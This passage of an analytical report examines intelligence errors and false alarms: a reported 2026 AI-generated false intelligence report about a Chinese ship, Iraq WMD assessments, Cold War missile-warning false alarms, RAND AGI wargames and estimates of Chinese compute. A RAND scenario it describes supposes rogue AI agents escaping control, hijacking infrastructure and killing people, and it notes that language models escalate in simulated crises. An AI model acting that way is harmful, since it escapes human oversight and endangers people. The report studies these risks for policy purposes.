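*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on September 18, 2026, describes a more recent near miss. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The military began planning to intercept the ship.

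According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two of CNN's four unnamed sources said that armed Americans were preparing to board the ship, and the other two said that military aircraft were already in the air. The military then called off the operation because a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

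According to Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026), an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The intelligence had come from the American special operations headquarters for the Pacific, in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret government files and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to write the report. Before the operation began, officials examined the report closely and discovered how the analyst had made it. The Jerusalem Post instead credits an analyst with the discovery, though this may be a garbled account of the same events.

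The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. An official told Europa Press that the department would not discuss specific intelligence reports or alleged plans, but that it was committed to "rigorous verification" of intelligence. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately answer questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and nobody has said publicly which chatbot was involved.

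The account is plausible, but it depends on people whose names and motives are unknown. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the military in January to adopt AI faster, and some of these people may have wanted to slow that down. The remark about almost starting a war is also one person's opinion. Boarding a Chinese ship would have been a serious act, but Beijing could have responded with only a protest.

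The United States made a very similar mistake in 1993, before chatbots existed, when it accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. In that case the two governments had time to check the accusation. American ships and aircraft followed the *Yinhe* for weeks, until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port. The inspectors found none of the chemicals, but the United States refused to apologize.

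### How weak evidence came to look strong

A single source can look like several. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories nominally rested on four informants, but one of them, Curveball, supplied about 100 reports and the others supplied one each. The president's daily briefings made this worse, because a series of items from the same informant looked like growing confirmation. Curveball's reports also affected judgments about weapons he had never described. Some chemical weapons analysts set aside their doubts about Iraq's stockpiles because they thought the biological evidence was so good.

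Agencies can also agree on a conclusion while doubting each other's evidence. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence of a nuclear program but believed in the program partly because of the reports about Niger. The CIA put little weight on the Niger reports and relied on the tubes. A large majority of agencies held that Iraq had restarted its program, but a reader who only counted agencies would have missed this disagreement.

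A chatbot could make such overlaps harder to spot. If it combines a secret report and a news article from the same leak into one paragraph, the reader may not know that they share a source. In the case of the ship, officials seem to have found the mistake by asking where the report came from, which nobody could have learned from the text alone.

Investigators can also mistake an increase in their own surveillance for an increase in the target's activity. The commission found that the apparent rise in truck traffic at Iraqi depots in 2002 may have come from American satellites photographing the depots more often. A government that began watching a suspicious data center more closely could make the same mistake.

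Treating missing evidence as a sign of concealment is harder to avoid, because the inference is sometimes correct. In one memo to a senior official, the CIA wrote that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors showed the mobile laboratories were well hidden. But a failed search can never make it more likely that a weapon exists. At best it leaves the odds unchanged, if any weapon would be too well hidden to find.

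In a hypothetical case, an analyst is 90 percent sure that a country has a secret weapon. If the weapon exists, each search has a 20 percent chance of finding it. After ten independent searches find nothing, the analyst should be only about 49 percent sure, and after twenty, about 9 percent. But if the analyst began by thinking there was an even chance that the weapon, if it existed, was hidden too well for any search to find, they should still be about 82 percent sure after twenty failed searches.

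| Failed searches | Each could have found the weapon | Even chance that none could |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 49% | 83% |
| 20 | 9% | 82% |

Much therefore depends on how good the analyst thinks the other side is at hiding things. The discovery of 1991 gave American analysts good reason to think Iraq was good at it, but they mistakenly used this belief to explain everything, including a wall that made one informant's story physically impossible. They could have asked what Iraq would have had trouble hiding. During the Second World War Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Britain, looked through lists of lectures at German universities and saw that most physicists were teaching as usual. That suggested there was no huge secret project, and the Germans were unlikely to have thought of faking the lists.

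Analysts and leaders also have less chance to catch such errors when they think they are running out of time. In October 2002 Bush said that the United States could not wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud. By March 2003 UN inspectors had been back in Iraq for less than four months and had found no sign of a revived nuclear program. The IAEA had also shown that the Niger documents were forgeries. The inspectors wanted more time, but American troops were already in the Gulf, and the Bush administration did not want to keep them there through the summer.

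The deadline for striking one target can also come from another. The United States fired missiles at a factory in Khartoum and a camp in Afghanistan on August 20, 1998, because the CIA expected bin Laden to be at the camp that day. The factory could not move, so the Americans could have spent months collecting more soil samples before striking it.

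## False alarms in nuclear early-warning systems

American analysts had years to study Iraq's weapons, but an officer watching for nuclear missiles has minutes to decide whether a warning is real. A government that fired its missiles because of a false warning would be retaliating by mistake, not striking preventively, but it would have made the same kind of error as the analysts did, a false positive. American and Soviet officers dealt with many false warnings during the Cold War, and none led to a launch.

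### How a warning reaches the president

After two false alarms in June 1980, US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the American warning system. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), they explain that satellites would detect an attack first, from the heat of the missiles' exhaust, and radars would pick up the missiles some minutes later. Computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, combined the data. They sent the results to the Pentagon, its backup site in Maryland and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. These posts also received some data directly from the sensors.

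A missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast would take much less. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, understood that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, according to a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012).

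When a signal needed explaining, duty officers at the four posts held a missile display conference by telephone. If NORAD's commander thought the threat might be real, senior officers joined a threat assessment conference, which could send command aircraft into the air. The president would have joined a missile attack conference, but as of October 1980 nobody had called one.

### How often the alarms went off

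Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences over eighteen months.

| | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Display conferences about a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

Officers held the routine conferences for reasons such as a satellite picking up some other source of heat or someone repositioning a sensor, so these were not near misses. There was only one threat assessment conference for about every 960 display conferences. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors, lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on June 6, 1980. That entry is probably wrong, because a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), says the alarm stayed below that level.

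Two of the four serious alarms came from real objects. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook a falling piece of an old rocket for a submarine-launched missile, and in March 1980 a missile launched by a Soviet submarine in training seemed to be heading for the United States. The other two came from NORAD's computers. NORAD officials thought their equipment produced false information only two or three times a year, though nobody had kept records. By that estimate, computer errors were very rare, but they caused half the serious alarms, perhaps because officers had much less practice recognizing them.

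### NORAD's computers, 1979 and 1980

On November 9, 1979, warning screens showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, although he was not aboard. Radar sites reported no missiles, and within eight minutes NORAD concluded that there was no attack.

Engineers had been testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live screens. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats this account. But NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote after four months of tests that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person or a machine had caused it. NORAD had earlier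 asked for a separate computer for testing but didn't get the money. After the alarm, the Air Force built a $16 million test center.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

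At about 2:25 a.m. on June 3, SAC's screen showed two missiles from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC called NORAD, whose screens showed nothing because their data came by another route. About two minutes after the first false reading, SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 missiles from Soviet silos. Twelve minutes into the alarm, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and soon afterward 220 that had supposedly landed.

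Officers at all the posts realized within minutes that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, and the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed from post to post. Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, and the Pacific Command's flying command post took off. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false reading.

NORAD then ran the same equipment again to find the fault. It had installed a program to catch any repeat of the error, but the program failed, according to *False Missile Alert* (1980), a U.S. Department of Defense memo to Carter. On June 6 the false warning recurred, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

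Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, since people had correctly judged the faulty data and done nothing irrevocable. In 1985 a GAO official told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both descriptions are defensible, since bomber crews started their engines in response to an attack that didn't exist, but were still far from attacking the Soviet Union.

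In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, is more critical of the officers. He asks why the duty officer called a higher-level conference about data that everyone already thought were false. Hart and Goldwater say the conference was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but Podvig finds this too generous. He thinks the officers were working through checklists that didn't cover what to do when they distrusted the machine. In his view, "having a human in the loop does not really guarantee anything".

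In the best-known story about these alarms, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to June 3, 1980. June fits better because that alarm happened at night and the false readings rose from 200 to 2,020.

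False alarms can also worry the other side. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. In 1980 reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond, setting off a chain reaction. An official could only say he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

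### The Soviet satellites, 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. A siren went off, and the screens indicated one American missile launch, then four more. Tensions were already high because Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month, killing 269 people. As Korducki (2025) recounts in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, Petrov had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, and neither telescopes nor radars confirmed the launches. He reported a false alarm, though he wasn't certain it was one.

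Reflected sunlight probably caused the alarm. The satellites watched the American missile fields from a very low angle, which normally kept reflected sunlight out of their sensors. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculate that the sun, the missile fields and the satellite were aligned when the alarm occurred, so high clouds could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor. They are guessing that such clouds were present. But the next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a different angle, as it would have if reflections were the problem.

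Petrov often gets credit for preventing a nuclear war. Podvig admires his courage but told Korducki that "nobody would've pressed the button" on that evidence. The alarm also went to higher command posts automatically, so Petrov couldn't have stopped it from reaching them. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), Soviet leaders would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it physically possible to send a launch order. They would then have waited for confirmation, usually from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Chatham House credits Petrov's report only with calming a situation in which leaders might have issued the preliminary command.

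### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It climbed to 1,453 kilometers, according to a history by the US European Command (EUCOM). It looked to Russian radar crews like a Trident missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but the message never reached the crews, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. President Boris Yeltsin, his defense minister and the chief of the General Staff each received a briefcase for authorizing a nuclear launch. Within minutes, the radars showed that the rocket was flying away from Russia.

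A former CIA official called the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) questions that claim, which does seem exaggerated. If Russia still followed the Soviet procedure that Podvig describes, Yeltsin would have waited for an explosion before ordering a launch. Soviet leaders might not have retaliated even then, because they could have taken a single missile for an accident.

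### Two kinds of sensor

American engineers call it dual phenomenology when an attack is confirmed by sensors that detect physically different things. Satellites detect heat and radars detect solid objects, so sunlight on clouds can cause a false alarm in a satellite's heat sensor but not in a radar. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which would not have triggered a heat sensor designed to detect rocket exhaust. By Bayes' rule, confirmation from a second sensor that fails for different reasons is much stronger evidence of an attack than confirmation from another sensor of the same kind.

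This didn't prevent the alarms of June 1980, because the fault was in the equipment that relayed NORAD's results. Officers caught the error because they could also see the sensor data directly. Afterward SAC told its duty officers to compare the relayed results with the sensor data, under most conditions, before sending crews to their aircraft.

A second sensor would also have been little help in 1995. The Norwegian rocket gave off heat and reflected radar waves, so heat sensors and radar could both have identified it as a large rocket. The Russians needed to know its purpose, which was in the lost message.

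### Launch on warning

Under a launch-on-warning policy, a government fires its missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. This appeals to planners who fear losing their missiles on the ground. It weakens human checks because leaders must decide before they can know whether anything has exploded, which would be the best evidence of an attack. An officer who takes time to resolve doubts also leaves the president less time to decide. During the radar alarm of October 1979, Colonel Odom wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

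After the false alarms of June 1980, Odom urged Brzezinski in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* to make American forces and their command system able to survive a very large attack. The president could then respond when he chose, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

The Soviet Union considered launch on warning in the late 1960s but rejected it, according to Podvig, because American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos and Soviet radars could not give leaders enough time to decide. The Soviet military could wait to retaliate even if it lost most of its forces. One document suggests that the military expected only about 15 percent of its mobile launchers to survive an attack, and thought those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

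Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed a nuclear response to reliable data on a missile launch. Podvig thinks the provision may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain, and that the old procedure probably remains in place.

### The odds of an accidental war

Defense officials blamed the alarms of 1979 and 1980 on a cheap chip and a wrong tape. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the real fault was how the military had designed and run the system. He calls such events normal accidents, failures to be expected in any system so complex. In June 1980, for example, a line check meant to make the system more reliable gave it a new way to fail. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan also thought the alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. He has a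 point about the system's design, and in 1985 GAO reported that the false events "have not stopped" despite the repairs. But people dismissed every one of these alarms, and his worst cases depend on how they would have behaved in conditions that never arose.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the chance that the United States or Russia will launch missiles because of a false alarm. The model combines the rate of false alarms in American records from 1977 to 1983 with the chance that an alarm reaches the president and the chance that the president then launches. The median estimate is 0.9 percent a year, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent.

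The range is so wide partly because neither of the last two steps has ever happened. For an event that has not occurred in n opportunities, Barrett and colleagues start by treating all probabilities as equally likely, then update on the record, which gives an average of 1/(n + 2). After ten harmless alarms, the average would be 1 in 12, even if the true chance was one in a million. They admit that their method probably overestimates some of the probabilities, but they also leave out many ways a war could start.

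The absence of such a war so far rules out little of the range. If the annual risk were 7 percent, the chance of going 40 years without one would be about 5 percent, so the top of the range looks too high. That chance would be 70 percent at an annual risk of 0.9 percent, and more than 99 percent at 0.02 percent.

The model is more useful for showing what the risk depends on. About half of the average risk comes from crises between the two countries, although the model's assumptions imply that they would be in crisis less than 0.2 percent of the time. Barrett and colleagues assume that leaders in a crisis would accept a warning from a single kind of sensor if nobody could explain it in time. Keeping both countries' missile submarines far from each other's coasts would allow more time, and in the model this lowers the median risk from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year.

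### AI in warning and command systems

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's AI center, argues that the agreement leaves out the harder problem. He sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he expects AI to spread through the intelligence, surveillance and planning systems around them. A leader could then make a nuclear decision without knowing that AI had shaped the evidence.

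Shanahan is particularly worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, which he expects to worsen under pressure. An unnoticed error could also pass from one AI system to another. He wants intelligence officers to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. He had in mind cases like the one reported in 2026, in which a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, though that case didn't involve nuclear forces.

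Shanahan called language models too brittle for such work in September 2025, and they have improved a lot since. That may not reduce the danger, because people tend to check a machine less when it is usually right. He accepts that AI could also improve early warning, for instance by tracking an adversary's forces more consistently.

During the June 1980 false alarm, SAC could call NORAD and ask whether its sensors had seen anything. Podvig suggests that if SAC's screen had instead shown an AI's assessment of the whole situation, NORAD might not have been able to explain where that assessment came from. Better models might not remove this difficulty.

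### Why a suspected AI project is different

A government learns within about half an hour whether a missile warning was false, because any missiles would have arrived by then. But a government that suspects a rival of secretly building superintelligence may never get such a clear answer. If the expected system doesn't appear, the project may have been harmless, but it may also be late or well hidden, as American analysts assumed Iraq's weapons were.

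Warning officers also get a lot of practice. NORAD's officers held thousands of display conferences in eighteen months, and each time they soon learned that the signal was harmless. An intelligence agency might examine only a handful of suspicious AI projects in a decade, and it might never find out whether it was right about some of them.

Errors about suspected AI projects would more often resemble the Norwegian rocket than the faulty chip. A government could use satellite pictures, electricity use and chip orders to confirm that a large data center exists and still be wrong about its purpose.

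A government that suspected a rival AI project would usually have weeks or months, rather than minutes, to look for a second source, trace a report to its origin or question the rival over a hotline. In Barrett and colleagues' model, even a few extra minutes substantially cut the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. But the American government had months to check its evidence about Iraq and used them badly. A leader who feared losing the last chance to strike would also face much the same pressure as one under launch on warning.

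Strategic Air Command could reasonably act on doubtful evidence because it could start its bombers' engines and then shut them down. A government worried about a rival's AI project can also take reversible steps, such as protecting its own data centers or preparing a cyberattack without launching it. But it can't undo a bombing, and even preparations might alarm the rival, as the American alert alarmed Brezhnev.

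The Soviet Union could wait for proof because it expected to be able to retaliate after an attack. A government that thinks a rival's superintelligence would leave it defenseless cannot count on retaliating, so it may feel that it has to act on a warning without proof. If Fearon is right that well-protected nuclear forces would survive even against a rival with AGI, a nuclear power could misjudge an AI project for longer than its leaders may fear and still be able to retaliate.

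## Exercises and simulations of an AI crisis

Officials who may have to judge a rival's AI project can practice only on invented signals, whereas NORAD's officers practiced on thousands of real ones. By October 2025, the RAND Corporation had held 52 sessions on nine scenarios it wrote about AGI, and players had spent more than 1,400 hours in them, according to RAND's Rich Girven. The total has since reached hundreds, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

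Each session lasts two hours. In the usual version, ten to sixteen people play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The players discuss what it means, consider options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend a course of action. In a second turn, the crisis gets worse or takes an unexpected direction, and they advise the president again.

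### Two Moonshots

RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times, with 60 to 96 players in total if the groups were the usual size. The scenario involves a $200 billion Chinese program and an American company that says it has reached AGI. It resembles a decision about preventive attack because China has not yet harmed anyone.

The players had to decide whether to believe the company's announcement and the assumption behind China's schedule, that AGI was possible within 12 months. They wanted the government to be able to check such technical claims itself. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which European governments in a similar position had to rely on whatever the AI developer chose to share.

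The advice in Two Moonshots depended heavily on how much time a player thought was left, which depended on what the player meant by AGI. RAND notes that some definitions require only human-level ability, while others stress how quickly AGI could become superhuman. A country that reaches AGI under the first definition still has to put it to use in its factories and armed forces, which could take years. Under the second, its rivals may have only weeks to respond. Two officials who agree on all the intelligence could therefore still disagree about whether there was time to wait for more.

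Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. According to RAND, the government would have had to bypass its normal procedures to carry it out. The players' preference fits the framework of Burdette and Demelash, in which a durable lead makes preventive war more likely. Bypassing those procedures is worrying because they give other agencies a chance to object to weak evidence. The Department of Energy's doubts about Iraq's aluminum tubes did not prevent a mistake, but they did have to be recorded.

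Many of the concrete proposals concerned the American AI industry. Players often recommended investing in it and relaxing energy regulations, and they discussed giving AI companies access to proprietary or even classified data. These steps would speed up American AI development without interfering with China's.

It is less clear whether anyone proposed an attack. According to RAND's summary of the exercise, some players favored "actions to counter China's AI progress", and others considered options that "could undermine strategic and crisis stability" between the two countries. Hacking a Chinese data center or tightening the embargo on chips would fit both descriptions. The summary does not mention sabotage or military strikes, so it is not evidence that players accepted or rejected them.

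The players who worried more about falling behind China than about dangers to humanity wanted to slow China or speed up the United States, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

In Two Moonshots, fear of AI itself made players more interested in a deal. This fits poorly with one argument behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which Hendrycks and his co-authors count the danger that a rival will lose control of its AI as a reason to sabotage the rival's project. The two could still be compatible, since a government might seek a deal first and turn to sabotage if talks failed. The two-hour exercise was too short to test this.

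### Robot Insurgency

The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack that has taken over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants, and has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and the players don't know who is responsible. A week later in the story, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and have since spread around the world, taking over factories.

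RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with 50 players in all. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts, most of them apparently from RAND or other research organizations. The mix of players varied widely between groups. Everyone in the fourth group had worked in government, while the third had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior.

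In every group, the players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they blamed, and the RAND summary calls the responses they favored "mutually incompatible". The last column of this table shows what each response would mean if the players had blamed the wrong attacker, which is this report's inference and not a RAND finding.

| Who the players thought was responsible | Response they favored | If they were wrong |
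|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and act first to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | The United States starts a military crisis with a country that may be under the same attack |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China | If China was responsible, the United States shares its plans with the attacker |
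| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks | If China was responsible, the United States may let the attacker into its defenses |

In the scenario, a rogue AI was responsible. A government that had blamed China in the first turn would have spent a week preparing to fight the country whose help it now needed most. RAND reports what players would have done under each assumption, but not what share of them believed it, so we can't tell from the exercise how common this mistake would be.

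Players also said they would favor more aggressive action if they were unsure whether further attacks were coming. Better evidence about who was responsible would have helped them decide how to respond, but they felt pressure to decide before they had it.

Participants found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centers that might be compromised. Even so, many thought current American capabilities would not be enough. They doubted the government could shut down large numbers of infected machines, and they did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first.

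The finding about attribution also matters for sabotage. Even if MAIM can work without a known culprit, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, a state whose project had failed would want to know why, and an ordinary software bug could look like an attack. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted a way to tell accidents from deliberate attacks for much the same reason. If governments had openly threatened to sabotage each other's AI, each would have more reason to blame a rival for an accident.

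### What the exercises can't measure

Girven gives the goal of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness", and the method suits that goal. Notetakers record the discussion, and analysts then search the notes for questions the players could not answer and for plans or abilities they wished they had. This works well for discovering that officials would want better attribution, but it gives little basis for estimating how often they would attack.

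With only six groups in Two Moonshots, even a count of recommendations would be weak evidence of how often real governments would recommend a strike. If none of the six had recommended one, and the groups were independent and typical of real governments, the true share that would recommend a strike could still be as high as 39 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With ten groups, the limit would still be 26 percent. RAND's Viral Uplift scenario, about a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, had ten runs with 119 participants, according to RAND.

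RAND also made small changes to Robot Insurgency and its list of options between sessions to sharpen the discussion, so the runs were not exact repetitions. It chose many of the players because they worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, and such people may take AGI more seriously than the average cabinet member.

Players can suggest their own options, but more groups will probably discuss a cyberattack on a Chinese data center if the prepared list includes one. CNAS wants the government to hold an exercise on when and how to stop China, and that exercise would have to offer such options. RAND's Breakwater simulation of April 2026 similarly lets the United States and China choose a preventive cyberattack. How often either country attacks in a simulation depends heavily on the penalties that the designers attach to attacking.

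The two RAND scenarios have no Chinese team to respond to the players' moves, so a group can recommend a step it considers limited and never learn how China would interpret it. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine 2026) describes a closed-door simulation, which Swaine helped organize, with teams from both countries. The American team thought it was signaling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. One episode can't show how often this happens, but an exercise with only Americans would miss this kind of error.

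*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) came closer to measuring what causes escalation. The 580 players worked in teams as the leaders of a country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Some teams had a cyberweapon that could disable the rival's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own system was vulnerable to such a weapon. The researchers could compare teams that faced the same crisis with different information.

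Teams that feared for their own systems did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, although some handed launch authority to lower commanders or to machines. Teams with the cyberweapon posed the greater danger, because they became too confident in it and planned more aggressive attacks on the rival's forces. In terms of the strike threshold, they overestimated q, the chance that the attack would work. A government with secret access to a rival's data center might make the same mistake. The fearful teams' restraint is less reassuring about sabotage, because using nuclear weapons first is a far more drastic step than sabotaging a computer.

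Researchers can run many more games if language models play all the parts, but the results are evidence about the models. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) had AI players lead two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute, and argues that nobody yet knows why models escalate. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in an invented crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on much of the overall strategy, but could be more aggressive and differed in many individual actions. Those models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently, but researchers would still have to compare the newer models with people before using them to predict what people would do.

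### Survey experiments on preventive force

Surveys can reach far more people than exercises and can vary one fact at a time. Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, asked about 760 people in Britain and 1,270 in the United States to imagine a country with unclear motives that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. Respondents then said whether they would support an attack on its nuclear sites.

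| | Support for attacking a non-democracy | Support for attacking a democracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 34% | 21% | 13 points |
| United States | 53% | 42% | 11 points |

The facts about the nuclear program were the same in both versions. Respondents seem to have been less willing to attack a democracy mostly because they found democracies less threatening and felt worse about attacking them. They did not expect attacking a democracy to hurt their own country much more or to be much more likely to fail. So a government may find it easier to win support for bombing China than for bombing a friendlier country, even if the evidence about the two AI projects is equally weak.

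The American figure of 53 percent is a poor guide to support for a strike on China, because the imaginary country had no bomb yet, while China could respond with nuclear weapons. Respondents also read as fact that the bomb was six months away, with no warning that such estimates are sometimes badly wrong, as they were about Iraq in 1981 and 2003.

The chance of success also affects which kind of attack people prefer. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) surveyed Americans on whether the United States should use conventional or nuclear weapons to destroy a hypothetical al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear weapon. When both were 90 percent likely to work, about 19 percent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike had only a 45 percent chance, about 51 percent did. If the public reasoned the same way about AI, telling people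 that sabotage would probably fail might lead some of them to favor bombing instead of restraint.

Neither experiment varied how sure the intelligence agencies were. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) gave national security professionals descriptions of proposed military operations, with the chances stated either in words or in numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky action and more interested in gathering further information. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those whose judgment was worst.

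That second result is a problem for any government trying to use a formal threshold. If an analyst writes that a foreign data center is "possibly" part of a secret superintelligence project, the president has to guess whether that means 5 percent or 50. Writing "27 percent" would probably make the president more careful, but only if the analyst had good grounds for the number.

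## How well states can judge a rival's AI progress

Outsiders can learn a good deal about an AI project's buildings and machines, but much less about what the machines are doing.

### What outsiders can and cannot see

A good public example is Huawei's data center campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its computing power for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so Cottier and Bye could estimate the campus's power capacity from its cooling. They counted the cooling units in satellite pictures, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and concluded that four buildings could support 286 megawatts of computers. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside, assuming that chips go into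 use four months after sale. By their estimate, the three buildings already running hold about 113,000 Huawei chips, with about as much total computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a dated log of the site, lists the signs that a building was in use: colored blurs that meant the cooling fans were turning, water vapor above the towers, and cars parked outside. Cottier and Bye also used cooling to avoid an overestimate. Buildings in the campus's north zone look nearly identical to the rest but have far fewer cooling towers, so they probably don't hold powerful AI chips.

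The estimate is still rough, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, nearly a factor of four. Satellites also can't photograph the racks, so Epoch assumes that about 76 percent of them are full, a figure reported for the whole district.

Chip purchases and job advertisements also leave records, and companies publish papers and release models that anyone can test. But a company can keep a new algorithm or a finished model secret, and outsiders usually can't tell how it is using its chips. Cottier and Bye think Horinger probably serves a mix of users. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses its computing power without something like a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers. A second ChinaTalk article estimates the uses from likely demand. It attributes about 32 percent of the total to surveillance,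 military-related work, recommendation systems and unknown uses, which it describes as the hardest to estimate.

Some of the computing isn't even in China. ServerNews (2026), a Russian trade site citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that China will get the equivalent of about a million H100s from foreign cloud providers in 2026. That is some twelve times what Horinger has running. If the providers track how much they rent to Chinese customers, they don't seem to tell the American government, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*

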